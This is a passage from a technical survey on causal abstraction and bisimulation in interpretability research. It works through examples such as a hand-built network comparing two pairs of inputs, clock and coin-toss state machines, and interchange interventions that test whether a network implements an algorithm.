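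The most direct evidence that the network uses these states came from interchange interventions, in which X replaced an activation with one from another sequence. In the easiest setting, a replacement from a different cluster changed the output much more than one from the same cluster. This difference was about a third as large in the middle setting and almost vanished in the hardest. Decoding a state, and even finding that its transitions are roughly correct, therefore does not show that the output depends on it.

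Examining the computation step by step can also reveal structure that the final activations alone would not. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer. They found that its attention mechanism, which collects information from earlier tokens, adds a separate correction to the belief for each earlier token instead of updating the belief one token at a time. The weight of each correction shrinks with distance, and in one process it falls by 45% for each step back. The result is a fractal that differs from the true beliefs, which the rest of the layer then turns into a close match.

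*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies models that track a series of rearrangements, like someone following shuffled cups. Three cups have six possible arrangements, and each swap of two cups changes the arrangement from even to odd or back. This property, called parity, gives a correct two-state description of the process, but knowing it rules out only half of the arrangements. One algorithm in the paper computes parity first and the remaining information separately. Other algorithms reach the same final arrangement by a different route, so decoding the answer doesn't show which algorithm a model uses. Exchanging activations between two inputs with the same parity can show this, because the inputs differ only in the remaining information.

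### Replacing a policy with a discrete model

A finite model can also make a learned policy easier to verify. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) start with a neural network policy trained in an environment with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. They run the policy and train another network on the recordings. This produces a finite MDP, a map from the original states to its states, a map from its actions to the original actions, and a simplified policy that works in both systems. Standard verification software can then calculate, for example, the probability that the simplified policy reaches an unsafe state.

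The training penalises two average errors, L_R for rewards and L_P for the probabilities of the next discrete state. A one-step calculation shows how they limit the average gap D between the simplified policy's values in the two systems. Suppose that rewards span a range of at most 1, so values span at most 1/(1 − γ), and that the averages are over the states the policy visits in the long run. Then

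D ≤ L_R + γL_P/(1 − γ) + γD.

The three terms come from the error in the immediate reward, the error in the next-state probabilities, and the gap that remains at the next state. Solving for D gives an upper bound of (L_R + γL_P/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and L_R = L_P = 0.001, the average gap is at most 0.1, where values can differ by as much as 10.

Delgrange and colleagues prove bounds on both bisimulation distances and values, and show how to estimate the errors from samples. These errors are averages over visited states, so a rare but dangerous state can have a large error and barely change the average. The guarantees apply to the simplified policy, so anyone who deploys the original network instead needs separate evidence that the two policies act alike.

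### Shrinking the network itself

In *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, Prabhakar (2021) applies bisimulation to the units of a network rather than to states over time. Two units in the same layer can merge if they have the same activation function, the same bias (a constant added to the input), and the same total incoming weight from each block of units in the previous layer. This is a condition on incoming weights, whereas lumpability is a condition on the probabilities of moving from a state to each block.

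In Prabhakar's example, two units in one layer always have equal activations. One unit in the next layer receives them with weights 1 and 3, and another with weights 2 and 2. If both activations are 0.5, each receiving unit gets a total input of 2. A single unit with activation 0.5 and a weight of 4 gives the same input, so each pair can merge. Repeating the argument layer by layer proves that the reduced network gives the same output as the original for every input.

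This is a much stronger guarantee than testing can provide. But trained weights seldom match exactly, so Prabhakar also defines an approximate version that allows small differences and bounds their effect on the output. The reduced network is quicker to verify, though it still consists of weighted sums and may be no easier for a person to interpret.

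## Causal abstraction and its definitions

Prabhakar's merged network gives the same output as the original for every input. Causal abstraction also requires two systems to agree when someone intervenes partway through the computation. Researchers have proposed several definitions since 2017, and most fix a shortcoming in an earlier one.

### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use cholesterol to illustrate the problem. Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it increased the disease and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In the paper's model, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. A diet that adds 10 units of LDL and a diet that adds 10 units of HDL both raise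 the total by 10, but the first increases the risk and the second reduces it. A model whose only variables are total cholesterol and heart disease therefore cannot predict the effect of raising the total by 10.

Their definition, exact transformation, rules out such models. It uses two maps. The first, τ, is an abstraction map from low-level states to high-level states. The second, ω, translates each allowed intervention on the low-level model into an intervention on the high-level model. Both models can be random, so an intervention i on the low-level model produces a probability distribution over its states, P_L^i, and an intervention j on the high-level model produces P_H^j. The condition is

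τ(P_L^i) = P_H^ω(i) for every allowed low-level intervention i,

where τ(P_L^i) gives each high-level state the total probability of the low-level states that map to it. This is the commuting condition for interventions.

The map ω must meet two further requirements. Each allowed high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention, so that it can be carried out. The map must also preserve order. One intervention extends another if it fixes every variable the other fixes, to the same values, and possibly fixes more variables. If j extends i, then ω(j) must extend ω(i).

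To see why order matters, suppose that X₁ is always 1 unless someone changes it, that X₂ varies, and that the high-level variable is their sum. Fixing X₂ at 0 makes the sum 1, and fixing X₁ at 0 as well makes it 0. An experimenter can take the second step without undoing the first. But the corresponding steps in the high-level model, "fix the sum at 1" and "fix the sum at 0", contradict each other.

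Averages sometimes work where total cholesterol failed. Suppose two taps feed three tanks. The first tap sends 50%, 30% and 20% of its water to the three tanks, and the second sends 10%, 10% and 80%. All the water ends up in the tanks, so the average amount per tank is 2/3 of the average amount per tap, whichever tap the water came from. A model with only these two averages correctly predicts the effect of setting both taps, or of setting all three tanks. If the second tap leaked half its water, the average per tap would no longer determine the average per tank. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for linear models. The allowed interventions matter here too. Fixing only one tap has no counterpart in the model of averages, because it affects the average per tap without fixing it.

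### Two ways to pass too easily

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that exact transformation can hold between models that differ in important ways. One reason is that the definition compares probabilities, which can hide differences in individual cases.

For example, suppose a message X and a random key K are each one bit. The encrypted message Y equals X if K is 0 and the opposite of X if K is 1. In a rival model, Y equals K, and X has no effect on it. If the key is a fair coin toss, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both models, whatever value X is given. The rival model is therefore an exact transformation of the true one, even if we allow every intervention on X and Y. Yet in any particular transmission, changing the message changes Y in the true model but not in the rival. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar example, in which the high-level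 model is still an exact transformation after a causal link is removed from it.

The other reason is that modellers can choose ω separately from τ. Suppose a switch controls a lamp, so the lamp is on exactly when the switch is on. In a backwards model, the lamp controls the switch. If the only allowed interventions are setting the switch in the true model and setting the lamp in the backwards one, then ω can translate "turn the switch on" as "turn the lamp on". Each intervention leaves both the switch and the lamp on, so the backwards model passes although it reverses cause and effect.

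Beckers and Halpern deal with the first problem in their definition of uniform transformation, and with both in a stricter definition, τ-abstraction. τ-abstraction compares the models one context at a time, where a context assigns a value to every external factor, such as the key K. It also derives the translation of interventions from τ. To translate a low-level intervention, we list all the low-level states compatible with it and apply τ to each. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the translation fixes those variables at those values. Otherwise the intervention has no translation and cannot be allowed.

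Let M(u, i) be the state that a model M reaches in context u under intervention i. Let τ_U map low-level contexts to high-level contexts, and let ω_τ be the translation derived from τ. The high-level model M_H is a τ-abstraction of the low-level model M_L if

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i))

for every low-level context u and every allowed intervention i. As Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) explain in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, τ must also reach every high-level state, and τ_U every high-level context.

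The rival model of encryption now fails because, when the key is 0, setting X to 1 instead of 0 changes Y in the true model but not in the rival. The backwards lamp model also fails. Since τ leaves every state unchanged, setting the switch can only translate to the same intervention in the backwards model, where it has no effect on the lamp.

Beckers and Halpern's voting example illustrates which interventions have a translation. Two advertisements influence how 99 voters, in three groups of 33, cast their votes. The high-level model includes the advertisements, the number of yes votes in each group, and the winner. Fixing all 33 votes in a group so that 20 are yes translates to fixing that group's count at 20. But fixing one person's vote at yes guarantees only that the count is from 1 to 33. Fixing a single vote has no translation because no intervention on the count has that effect.

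### Strong and constructive abstraction

Modellers can still choose which of the translatable interventions to allow. If they allow none, τ-abstraction compares only the undisturbed behaviour of the two models. Strong abstraction limits this choice by requiring that every intervention on the high-level variables be allowed, and therefore have a low-level counterpart. This requirement is not always reasonable. For example, Beckers and colleagues doubt that it is meaningful to change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant.

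Constructive abstraction restricts the form of τ. It divides the low-level variables into separate groups, with one group for each high-level variable and possibly another for variables left out of the high-level model. Each high-level variable is a function of its own group alone. The voting model has this form, since each count depends only on the votes in one group. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice, and they conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive under a few technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so some such conditions are necessary for the conjecture to hold.

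### A network that compares two pairs

The four-input circuit, in which B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ match, B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ match, and C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match, is a constructive abstraction of a small neural network. Geiger, Harding and Icard designed the network by hand. It has four inputs x₁ to x₄, two hidden layers of four units each, H₁ to H₄ and K₁ to K₄, and one output unit Y. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations, written as a row, by a matrix of weights. It then replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. These are the rows of the three matrices:

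| Row | W₁ (inputs to H) | W₂ (H to K) | W₃ (K to Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | −1, 1, 0, 1 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0, 0, −1, 1 | −1, 1, 0, 1 | −0.99 |

The first column of W₁ gives H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the second gives H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At most one of these is positive, and their sum p is the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂. In the same way, H₃ + H₄ = q is the size of the difference between x₃ and x₄. The second hidden layer then computes K₁ = ReLU(p − q), K₂ = ReLU(q − p), K₃ = p and K₄ = q. Since K₁ + K₂ is the size of the difference between p and q, the output is

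Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

To compare the network with the circuit, we pair each input xᵢ with Aᵢ, the group {H₁, H₂} with B₁, the group {H₃, H₄} with B₂, and Y with C. We ignore K₁ to K₄. B₁ is 1 if H₁ and H₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, B₂ follows the same rule for H₃ and H₄, and C is 1 if Y is 0. With inputs of 0 or 1, there are four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | p, q | K₁ to K₄ | Sum before ReLU | Y | C |
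|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal | Unequal | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Unequal | Equal | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Unequal | Unequal | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.99 − 0.99 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit gives the same value of C in every case. The paper prints the last two weights in W₃ as +0.99, which must be a misprint. With that sign, two unequal pairs would give Y = 1.98 and therefore C = 0, which is wrong. A weight of exactly −1 would not work either, because Y would be 0 in all four cases.

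These four cases also cover interventions. Intervening on B₁ means setting H₁ and H₂ together, either to (0, 0) or to one of the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The later layers depend only on p and q, so the table gives the correct output whether p and q come from the inputs or from an intervention. There are 16 inputs and four options for each hidden pair (leave it alone or set it to one of three values), which makes 256 combinations, and the network and the circuit agree on all of them. For example, the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0 give C = 0. Setting H₃ and H₄ to 0 changes q from 1 to 0 and C to 1. Setting B₂ to 1 in the circuit also changes C to 1.

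Setting H₁ and H₂ both to 1 would break the agreement. The two activations are equal, so B₁ would count as 1, but p would be 2. If the second pair is also equal, Y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and C is 0, but the circuit gives 1. No input produces this pair of activations, and Geiger, Harding and Icard allow the maps to leave out such values. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition requires the maps to cover every possible activation, so this alignment would fail it.

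The range of inputs matters too. If the inputs could be any whole numbers, the network would give the wrong output when both pairs were unequal and one difference was more than 199 times the other. For instance, the inputs 1000, 0, 1, 0 give Y = 999 − 0.99 × 1001, or about 8, so the network treats one of the pairs as equal.

Matching outputs alone would not have singled out this circuit, because the rewired circuit, which compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, also has the same outputs as the network for all 16 inputs. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both set every hidden unit to zero, but A₁ equals A₃ only in the first. No function of the hidden units can therefore recover the first intermediate variable of the rewired circuit, so the rewired circuit is not a constructive abstraction of the network.

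### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

In the 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that three operations are enough to build any alignment of this kind. In the equality network they work as follows:

1. Dropping variables, or marginalisation, removes K₁ to K₄, so that Y depends directly on H₁ to H₄.
2. Merging variables turns H₁ and H₂ into one variable whose values are pairs, such as (1, 0). It does the same for H₃ and H₄.
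3. Merging values turns (0, 0) into 1, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into 0. It also turns the two possible values of Y, 0 and 0.01, into 1 and 0.

The third operation needs the most care, because values can be merged only if they have the same effects on everything the high-level model represents. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, of a bird trained to peck at anything red. A model of the bird can merge crimson with scarlet, since the bird pecks at both. Naming crimson as the cause of a peck would be misleading, because it suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet.

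This step can easily go wrong, as another of their examples shows. A network finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and its output is half their sum. For 5 and 3, the units are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues drop the third unit, so that the output takes x₁ + x₂ directly from the inputs, and merge the first two units into one variable. They then merge that variable's values into two, according to which number is larger. The resulting algorithm compares the numbers and selects the larger. They present it as a constructive abstraction of the network.

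Without interventions, the algorithm's comparison and output match the network on every input. But suppose we run the network on 3 and 5 and set the first two units to 2 and 0, their activations for the inputs 5 and 3. The network then outputs (2 + 0 + 3 + 5)/2 = 5. The matching intervention in the algorithm sets the comparison to "first number larger", so the algorithm outputs 3. Changing the algorithm's output rule would not help, because setting the units to 1 and 0 instead makes the network output 4.5, although the comparison is the same. So the algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of the network.

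A correct version merges pairs with the same sum, such as (2, 0) and (0, 2). The high-level variable is then the gap between the two numbers, and the output is (x₁ + x₂ + gap)/2. This algorithm also finds the larger number, but without selecting one of the two.

### Variables that share neurons

Constructive abstraction assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. Trained networks often spread several quantities over the same neurons, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extend the theory to cover this case.

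One of their examples is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its two hidden units store the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

h₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The inputs 1, 1 give activations h₁ and h₂ of about 1.28 and 0.60, and the inputs 0, 1 give about 0.34 and 0.94. To change the stored value of x₁ from 1 to 0 without changing that of x₂, we have to lower h₁ by about 0.94 and raise h₂ by about 0.34. Changing only one activation alters both stored values. For example, if we lower h₁ to 0.34 and leave h₂ at 0.60, the stored values become about 0.12 and 0.68, which match no input.

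An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. The general theory allows interventionals, the term Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use for any operation that turns a model's mechanisms into new ones. In this example, the interventional computes the hidden units as usual, undoes the rotation, replaces x₁ with 0 and reapplies the rotation.

This definition is very broad, so they single out sets of interventionals that follow the same two laws as ordinary interventions. Changes to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same variable must override the first. Setting individual digits of a number satisfies both laws. Changing the tens digit of 345 to 7 and the units digit to 2 gives 372 in either order, and setting the tens digit again replaces the 7. We can therefore treat the digits as separate variables, even though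 the model stores only one number. Flipping a bit breaks the second law, because doing it twice restores the original value.

An alignment map is an invertible re-description of a network's activations, such as a rotation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that it always gives an exact transformation. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some suitable re-description. They point to a network that was trained, rather than designed, to compare pairs. Researchers could not find the circuit by grouping the network's neurons until they rotated the activations in a hidden layer.

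Re-description can also connect systems that seem to work differently. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that compares A₁ with A₂ but never uses the result. It computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. If we define B₂ as 1 when the unused comparison and the final answer match, and 0 otherwise, we get an invertible map from this circuit to the original one, which has two intermediate comparisons. Whether the single-step circuit implements the original depends on which alignment maps we allow.

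### Approximate abstraction

Useful descriptions are often slightly wrong. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern give the example of a climate model that Krzysztof Chalupka and co-workers published in 2016. It reduces wind speeds and sea temperatures at many places in the equatorial Pacific to two simple variables, one for wind and one for temperature. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, a periodic warming of the ocean. The model's predictions of how the wind affects the sea are informative but only approximately right.

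Beckers and colleagues measure such errors by the largest distance between what the two models predict, over all the allowed interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a more general definition with three free choices:

- a similarity measure, which compares the high-level state that we get by intervening on the low-level system and translating the result with the state that we get by intervening on the high-level system directly;
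- a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how much each one counts;
- a summary statistic, such as the average, which turns the individual comparisons into one score.

In one of their examples, the low-level model adds two whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. To translate a number, we round it down. For 17 and 25, the exact sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the high-level model adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to at least 10, and 0 otherwise. If all last digits are equally likely, 45 of the 100 possible pairs cause an error, so the average error is 4.5. Other choices give very different scores for the same two models:

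| Similarity measure | Last digits | Summary statistic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | 0 to 9, equally likely | Average | 4.5 |
| Size of the error | 0 to 9, equally likely | Median | 0 |
| Size of the error | 0 to 9, equally likely | Largest | 10 |
| 1 if the sums match, 0 if not | 0 to 9, equally likely | Average | 0.55 |
| Size of the error | 0 to 4 only | Average | 0 |
| Size of the error | 5 to 9 only | Average | 10 |

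A single score therefore means little unless we know all three choices, and the right choices depend on the purpose. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that safety may require a perfectly accurate description for some inputs, while errors on others matter less. An average over all inputs could hide a failure on the few critical ones. A common score for neural networks, interchange intervention accuracy, averages a measure of whether the outputs match.

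The distribution also determines whether a score depends on a system's internal workings. LIME, a popular method for explaining a model's predictions, fits a simpler model to the original model's outputs on inputs near a chosen input. In this framework, LIME's accuracy score is an approximate abstraction score that gives weight only to interventions on the inputs, so two networks that produce the same outputs from the same inputs get the same score even if they compute those outputs differently.

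## How bisimulation and causal abstraction are related

We can compare bisimulation and causal abstraction by turning a state machine into a causal model with a separate variable for the machine's state at each step. For deterministic machines, the two conditions are then the same.

### Unrolling a machine over time

Let H₀, H₁, H₂, … be the hours that a 24-hour clock shows at successive ticks. The clock's rule F determines each variable after H₀ from the one before it. We model the 12-hour clock as a similar chain D₀, D₁, D₂, … with the rule G. We pair each Dₜ with Hₜ alone and merge hours by the map Π, so 3 and 15 both become 3. An intervention sets the clock to a chosen hour at a chosen tick. For example, setting H₅ to 15 translates to setting D₅ to 3.

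The same construction works for any deterministic rule F and any map Π from states to blocks. The following two statements are equivalent:

1. There is a rule G such that Π(F(s)) = G(Π(s)) for every state s.
2. Merging the values of each Hₜ by Π gives a constructive abstraction of the unrolled model, where interventions can set any Hₜ to any state.

The proof uses only the definitions. Suppose first that G exists, and consider any matching interventions on the two models. The models agree at step 0. Suppose they also agree at step t, so Dₜ = Π(Hₜ). At the next step, either the interventions fix both variables at matching values, or both rules apply and Dₜ₊₁ = G(Dₜ) = G(Π(Hₜ)) = Π(F(Hₜ)) = Π(Hₜ₊₁). By induction, the models agree at every step.

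Now suppose the merged model is a constructive abstraction, and take two states s and s′ in the same block. Setting Hₜ to s and setting it to s′ translate to the same intervention on Dₜ. The high-level model gives a single value of Dₜ₊₁ under that intervention, and this value must equal both Π(F(s)) and Π(F(s′)). States in the same block therefore have successors in the same block, which is Dehghani's condition for G to exist.

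This is why the day-and-night description also fails in the unrolled model. Geiger and colleagues give a minimal example, in which X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. If we merge the two values of X but keep Y's values, 2 and 3, separate, X no longer determines Y in the high-level model.

Bisimulation also requires merged states to have equal labels or rewards. If we add the label as an extra variable at each step and leave its values unmerged, the same proof covers bisimulation. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a related result in a more general setting, that a model-preserving abstraction is a map that sends each state to its block under a bisimulation.

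The closest published parallel to the unrolling proof is a theorem by Argyris and colleagues, who group a system's variables instead of its states. They prove that a grouping is a bisimulation of their kind exactly when the full and reduced systems agree from every starting state. In one of their examples, three on-off variables change as follows:

- x₁ becomes "x₂ or x₃";
- x₂ becomes "x₁ or x₃";
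- x₃ becomes "x₁ or x₂, and not x₃".

If w stands for "x₁ or x₂", then w becomes "w or x₃", and x₃ becomes "w and not x₃", so the reduced system does not need to track x₁ and x₂ separately. Setting the whole state partway through a run has the same effect on later steps as starting from that state, so if the original and reduced systems agree from every starting state, they also agree after these interventions.

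Constructive abstraction is more flexible than bisimulation in one respect, because the grouping can change from step to step. Suppose we only want to know whether it will be day or night after twelve ticks. At step 0 we group the hours 18 to 5 together, because they lead to day at step 12. At step 1 we group 19 to 6, and so on. Each high-level variable then copies the one before it. This description is correct and uses only two values per step, although no fixed rule can determine from day or night alone which of the two comes at the next tick.

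Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, applies a similar idea to computer programs. It proves facts about a program without running it on every input, for example by replacing each number with its sign. The sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors, so multiplication satisfies the commuting condition. Geiger and colleagues describe abstract interpretation as a special case of constructive abstraction in which each high-level variable corresponds to a single low-level one.

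But the sum of a positive and a negative number can have any sign, as 5 − 3 and 5 − 7 show. A program analyser typically returns "unknown" in such cases. This is safe because it does not rule out the true answer, but it is weaker than the exact agreement the commuting condition requires.

### When chance hides a difference

Random systems can satisfy one definition and not the other. The following machine tosses a fair coin at each step to choose its next state:

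| Present state | Next state after heads | Next state after tails |
|---|---|---|
| x | x | z |
| y | z | y |
| z | x | y |

States x and y form block A, and z forms block B. The machine moves from A to B with probability 1/2, whether it is in x or y, and always returns from B to A. The grouping is therefore lumpable, and if the block is the only label, x and y are bisimilar. But on any particular toss they go to opposite blocks, because heads keeps x in A and sends y to B, and tails does the reverse.

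In the unrolled causal model, the tosses are external factors. A two-state chain with the right probabilities is an exact transformation of this model, because exact transformation compares only probabilities. But τ-abstraction compares the models one toss at a time. Setting the state to x and setting it to y both translate to setting it to "A", but after heads one leads to A and the other to B, so the high-level model would have to give both. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) states the definition of constructive τ-abstraction with a separate map for the noise, which here is the tosses, and no such map can exist in this case.

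The agreement in probability also requires a fair coin. If heads has probability 0.6, the machine moves to B with probability 0.4 from x and 0.6 from y. Beckers and Halpern's intermediate definition, uniform transformation, rules out such coincidences. According to *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022), it requires the models to be consistent for every probability distribution over the low-level noise.

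We cannot detect the problem from transition probabilities alone. Suppose we swap the two outcomes for y, so that heads keeps the machine in y and tails sends it to z. With a fair coin, every transition probability stays the same, but x and y now lead to the same block whichever way the coin lands.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* separates three kinds of question that a high-level model might be used to answer: what tends to happen, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. One of its examples is a drug that requires two doses and helps only wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both. A high-level model can give the correct recovery rate, 85%, for patients who take both doses, but wrongly predict the same rate, rather than 50%, if everyone had to take both.

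The coin machine's two-state description gives correct answers to the first two kinds of question but not to the third, because it cannot express how x and y differ for a given toss. If the machine was in x and moved to B, the toss was tails, so it would have stayed in A if it had been in y.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the value-by-value requirement the abstract invariance condition. They note that it is hard to verify because the true mechanisms are rarely available. They instead propose a projected abstraction, which treats the lost detail as extra randomness.

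For example, they merge two cheap insurance plans, one that approves 90% of claims and another that approves 10%. "Choose a cheap plan" then means choosing one of the two at random. The first company offers the better plan four times as often as the worse one, and the second company does the reverse. A claim on a cheap plan is therefore approved 74% of the time with the first company and 26% with the second. As with weak lumpability, the prediction depends on the mix of cases inside the block.

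### Informational, causal and computational closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, study when a coarse description of a random process is self-contained. Their model is software, whose behaviour does not depend on the details of the transistors that run it. They define three properties:

- Informational closure: knowing the detailed past does not improve predictions of the coarse future for someone who already knows the coarse past.
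- Causal closure: if we group coarse histories by the coarse futures they predict, and group detailed histories in the same way, the two sets of groups correspond one to one.
- Computational closure: we can obtain the groups of coarse histories by merging groups of detailed histories, where the detailed histories in a group predict the same detailed future.

Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent. When the coarse state depends only on the present detailed state, either property implies computational closure, but the reverse does not hold.

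Other theorems link these properties to lumpability. If a stationary, aperiodic Markov chain can reach any state from any other and is strongly lumpable, the coarse process is informationally closed. The converse holds for such chains if the coarse process is itself a Markov chain. The groups of detailed histories always form a Markov chain. If that chain is weakly lumpable, merging its states gives a computationally closed process, but not necessarily an informationally closed one.

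An example from Rosas and colleagues shows the difference. States 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, merging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 produces a sequence of blocks that looks like fair coin tosses, but the exact state determines the next block.

The table applies the definitions to this chain, the coin machine and the clock.

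| System and grouping | Lumpability | Same next block for each value of the noise | Informational and causal closure | Computational closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour clock, by dial reading | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 24-hour clock, by day and night | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coin machine, {x, y} and {z} | Strong | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four-state chain, {1, 2} and {3, 4} | Weak only | No | No | Yes |

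The day-and-night clock is causally closed because we can work out the hour from a long enough record of day and night. Rosas and colleagues give a similar example with a cycle of four states. But this kind of closure does not guarantee correct predictions after an intervention. If someone moves the clock from 10 to 17, the record still shows five hours of day, so we would predict another, even though the next hour is night.

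The coin machine is closed because its state does not include the coin. Rosas and colleagues warn that unless the detailed system is fully observed, causal closure does not support claims about what would have happened. If we add the next toss to the state, closure fails, because the state then determines the next block. In the four-state chain, the state also determines the next block. State 1 amounts to "first block now, first block next", state 2 to "first block now, second block next", and so on.

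### States that never occur

The equivalence between bisimulation and constructive abstraction for deterministic machines relies on interventions that can set any state. Suppose a 24-hour clock has a faulty extra state, 24, which converts to 0 on the 12-hour clock but never changes when the clock ticks. From that state, ticking and then converting gives 0, while converting and then ticking gives 1. The commuting condition therefore fails, but only in a state the clock never reaches from an ordinary hour, so someone who only sets the clock to hours from 0 to 23 will not discover the fault.

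Tests on neural networks can have the same limitation. *Parasite Features* (2026) formulates constructive abstraction for a network as a condition on every pair of inputs: the network's output must match an algorithm's when some neurons take their values from one input while the network runs on the other. These values all come from real inputs, so the test doesn't cover the effects of other activations. That may be enough if the network will only ever run normally, but not if someone plans to edit its activations directly.

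Swapping the entire state tests even less. Suppose a recurrent network has read the first five symbols of one sequence, and we replace its state vector with the one it has after the first five symbols of a second sequence. From then on, it behaves as if it had read the second sequence's five symbols instead. The same is true of a finite-state machine. If we already know that the network and the machine agree on every sequence, including those that join the start of one sequence to the end of another, these swaps cannot reveal a disagreement. Interventions reveal more when they change only part of the state.

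### States with parts

Bisimulation treats each state as a single unit. Rosas explains that the name refers to systems that can simulate each other. Deterministic systems are bisimilar exactly when they behave the same under every sequence of inputs, so bisimilarity cannot distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function.

The original and rewired four-input circuits show why. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, the intermediate variables are (1, 1) in the original circuit, where each comparison is between equal inputs, and (0, 0) in the rewired circuit, where each is between unequal inputs. Both circuits then output 1, so bisimulation can match (1, 1) in one with (0, 0) in the other. If the output is the only label, the coarsest bisimulation groups the intermediate states of both circuits only by the output they lead to, which gives the blocks {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and {(0, 1), (1, 0)}.

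Causal abstraction can distinguish the circuits because it matches the intermediate variables individually, and holding the first one at 1 on these inputs changes only the rewired circuit's output. Geiger and colleagues relate this to the neuroscientist David Marr's algorithmic level, which lies between a system's physical details and its observable behaviour. Bisimulation could also distinguish the circuits if we labelled each state with the value of its first intermediate variable, but in a trained network someone would first have to find that variable.

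Requiring parts to match can also be too strict. Rosas and colleagues analyse the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which noisy on-off neurons settle into stored patterns. The probabilities of the network's next state depend only on how closely its current state resembles each stored pattern, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). States with the same list of resemblances therefore have the same probabilities for what happens next, and the whole list can serve as a single high-level state.

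Treating each resemblance as a separate variable does not give a constructive abstraction, because each one depends on every neuron. We also cannot set the resemblances independently, because a resemblance of 1 to one pattern fixes the activity of every neuron and therefore the resemblance to every other pattern.

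## Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

To test whether a trained network implements an algorithm, researchers intervene on both and compare the results. They usually don't know in advance where the network represents the algorithm's variables, or which activations stand for which values. Interchange interventions avoid the second problem by copying activations from another run of the same network.

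### Swapping activations between two inputs

The experiment has four steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model, with a variable for each intermediate result.
2. Choose a place in the network for each variable, such as a group of units.
3. Run the network on a base input, but give the chosen units the activations they have on a source input. In the algorithm, give the variable the value it has on the source input.
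4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

We can do one swap by hand on the network that compares two pairs. We assign B₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, to units H₁ and H₂, and B₂ to H₃ and H₄. The base input is 0, 0, 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 0, 0, 0.

| Run | H₁, H₂ | H₃, H₄ | Network's output Y | B₁, B₂ | Circuit's output C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 (False) | 1, 0 | 0 (False) |
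| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 (False) | 0, 1 | 0 (False) |
| Base, with H₁, H₂ and B₁ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 (True) | 0, 0 | 1 (True) |

The swap changes both outputs from False to True. Neither input gives True on its own, so the network cannot have copied this answer from either run.

We count the activations 1, 0 as "no match" because the circuit finds no match on the input that produced them, so we did not need to know how H₁ and H₂ encode the comparison. Geiger and colleagues note in their general theory of causal abstraction that this rule fails if two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable. We ruled out the rewired circuit, which compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, for this reason.

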